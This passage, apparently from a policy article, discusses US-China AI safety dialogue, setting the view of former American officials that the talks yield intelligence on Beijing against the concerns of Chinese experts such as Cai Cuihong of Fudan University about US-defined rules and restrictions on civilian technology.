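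Former American officials have defended the talks on other grounds. They argue that official discussions of AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Li similarly urges Americans to regard the unofficial meetings "as intelligence, not concession." This argument may persuade a skeptical member of Congress, but it could also confirm Chinese security officials' worst suspicions and give them good reason to tell their country's scientists to say less.

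Some Chinese experts already worry that the talks could serve the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on testing and incident reports, but says China would not accept a passive role in rules or reviews that Washington alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian technology and scientific exchange.
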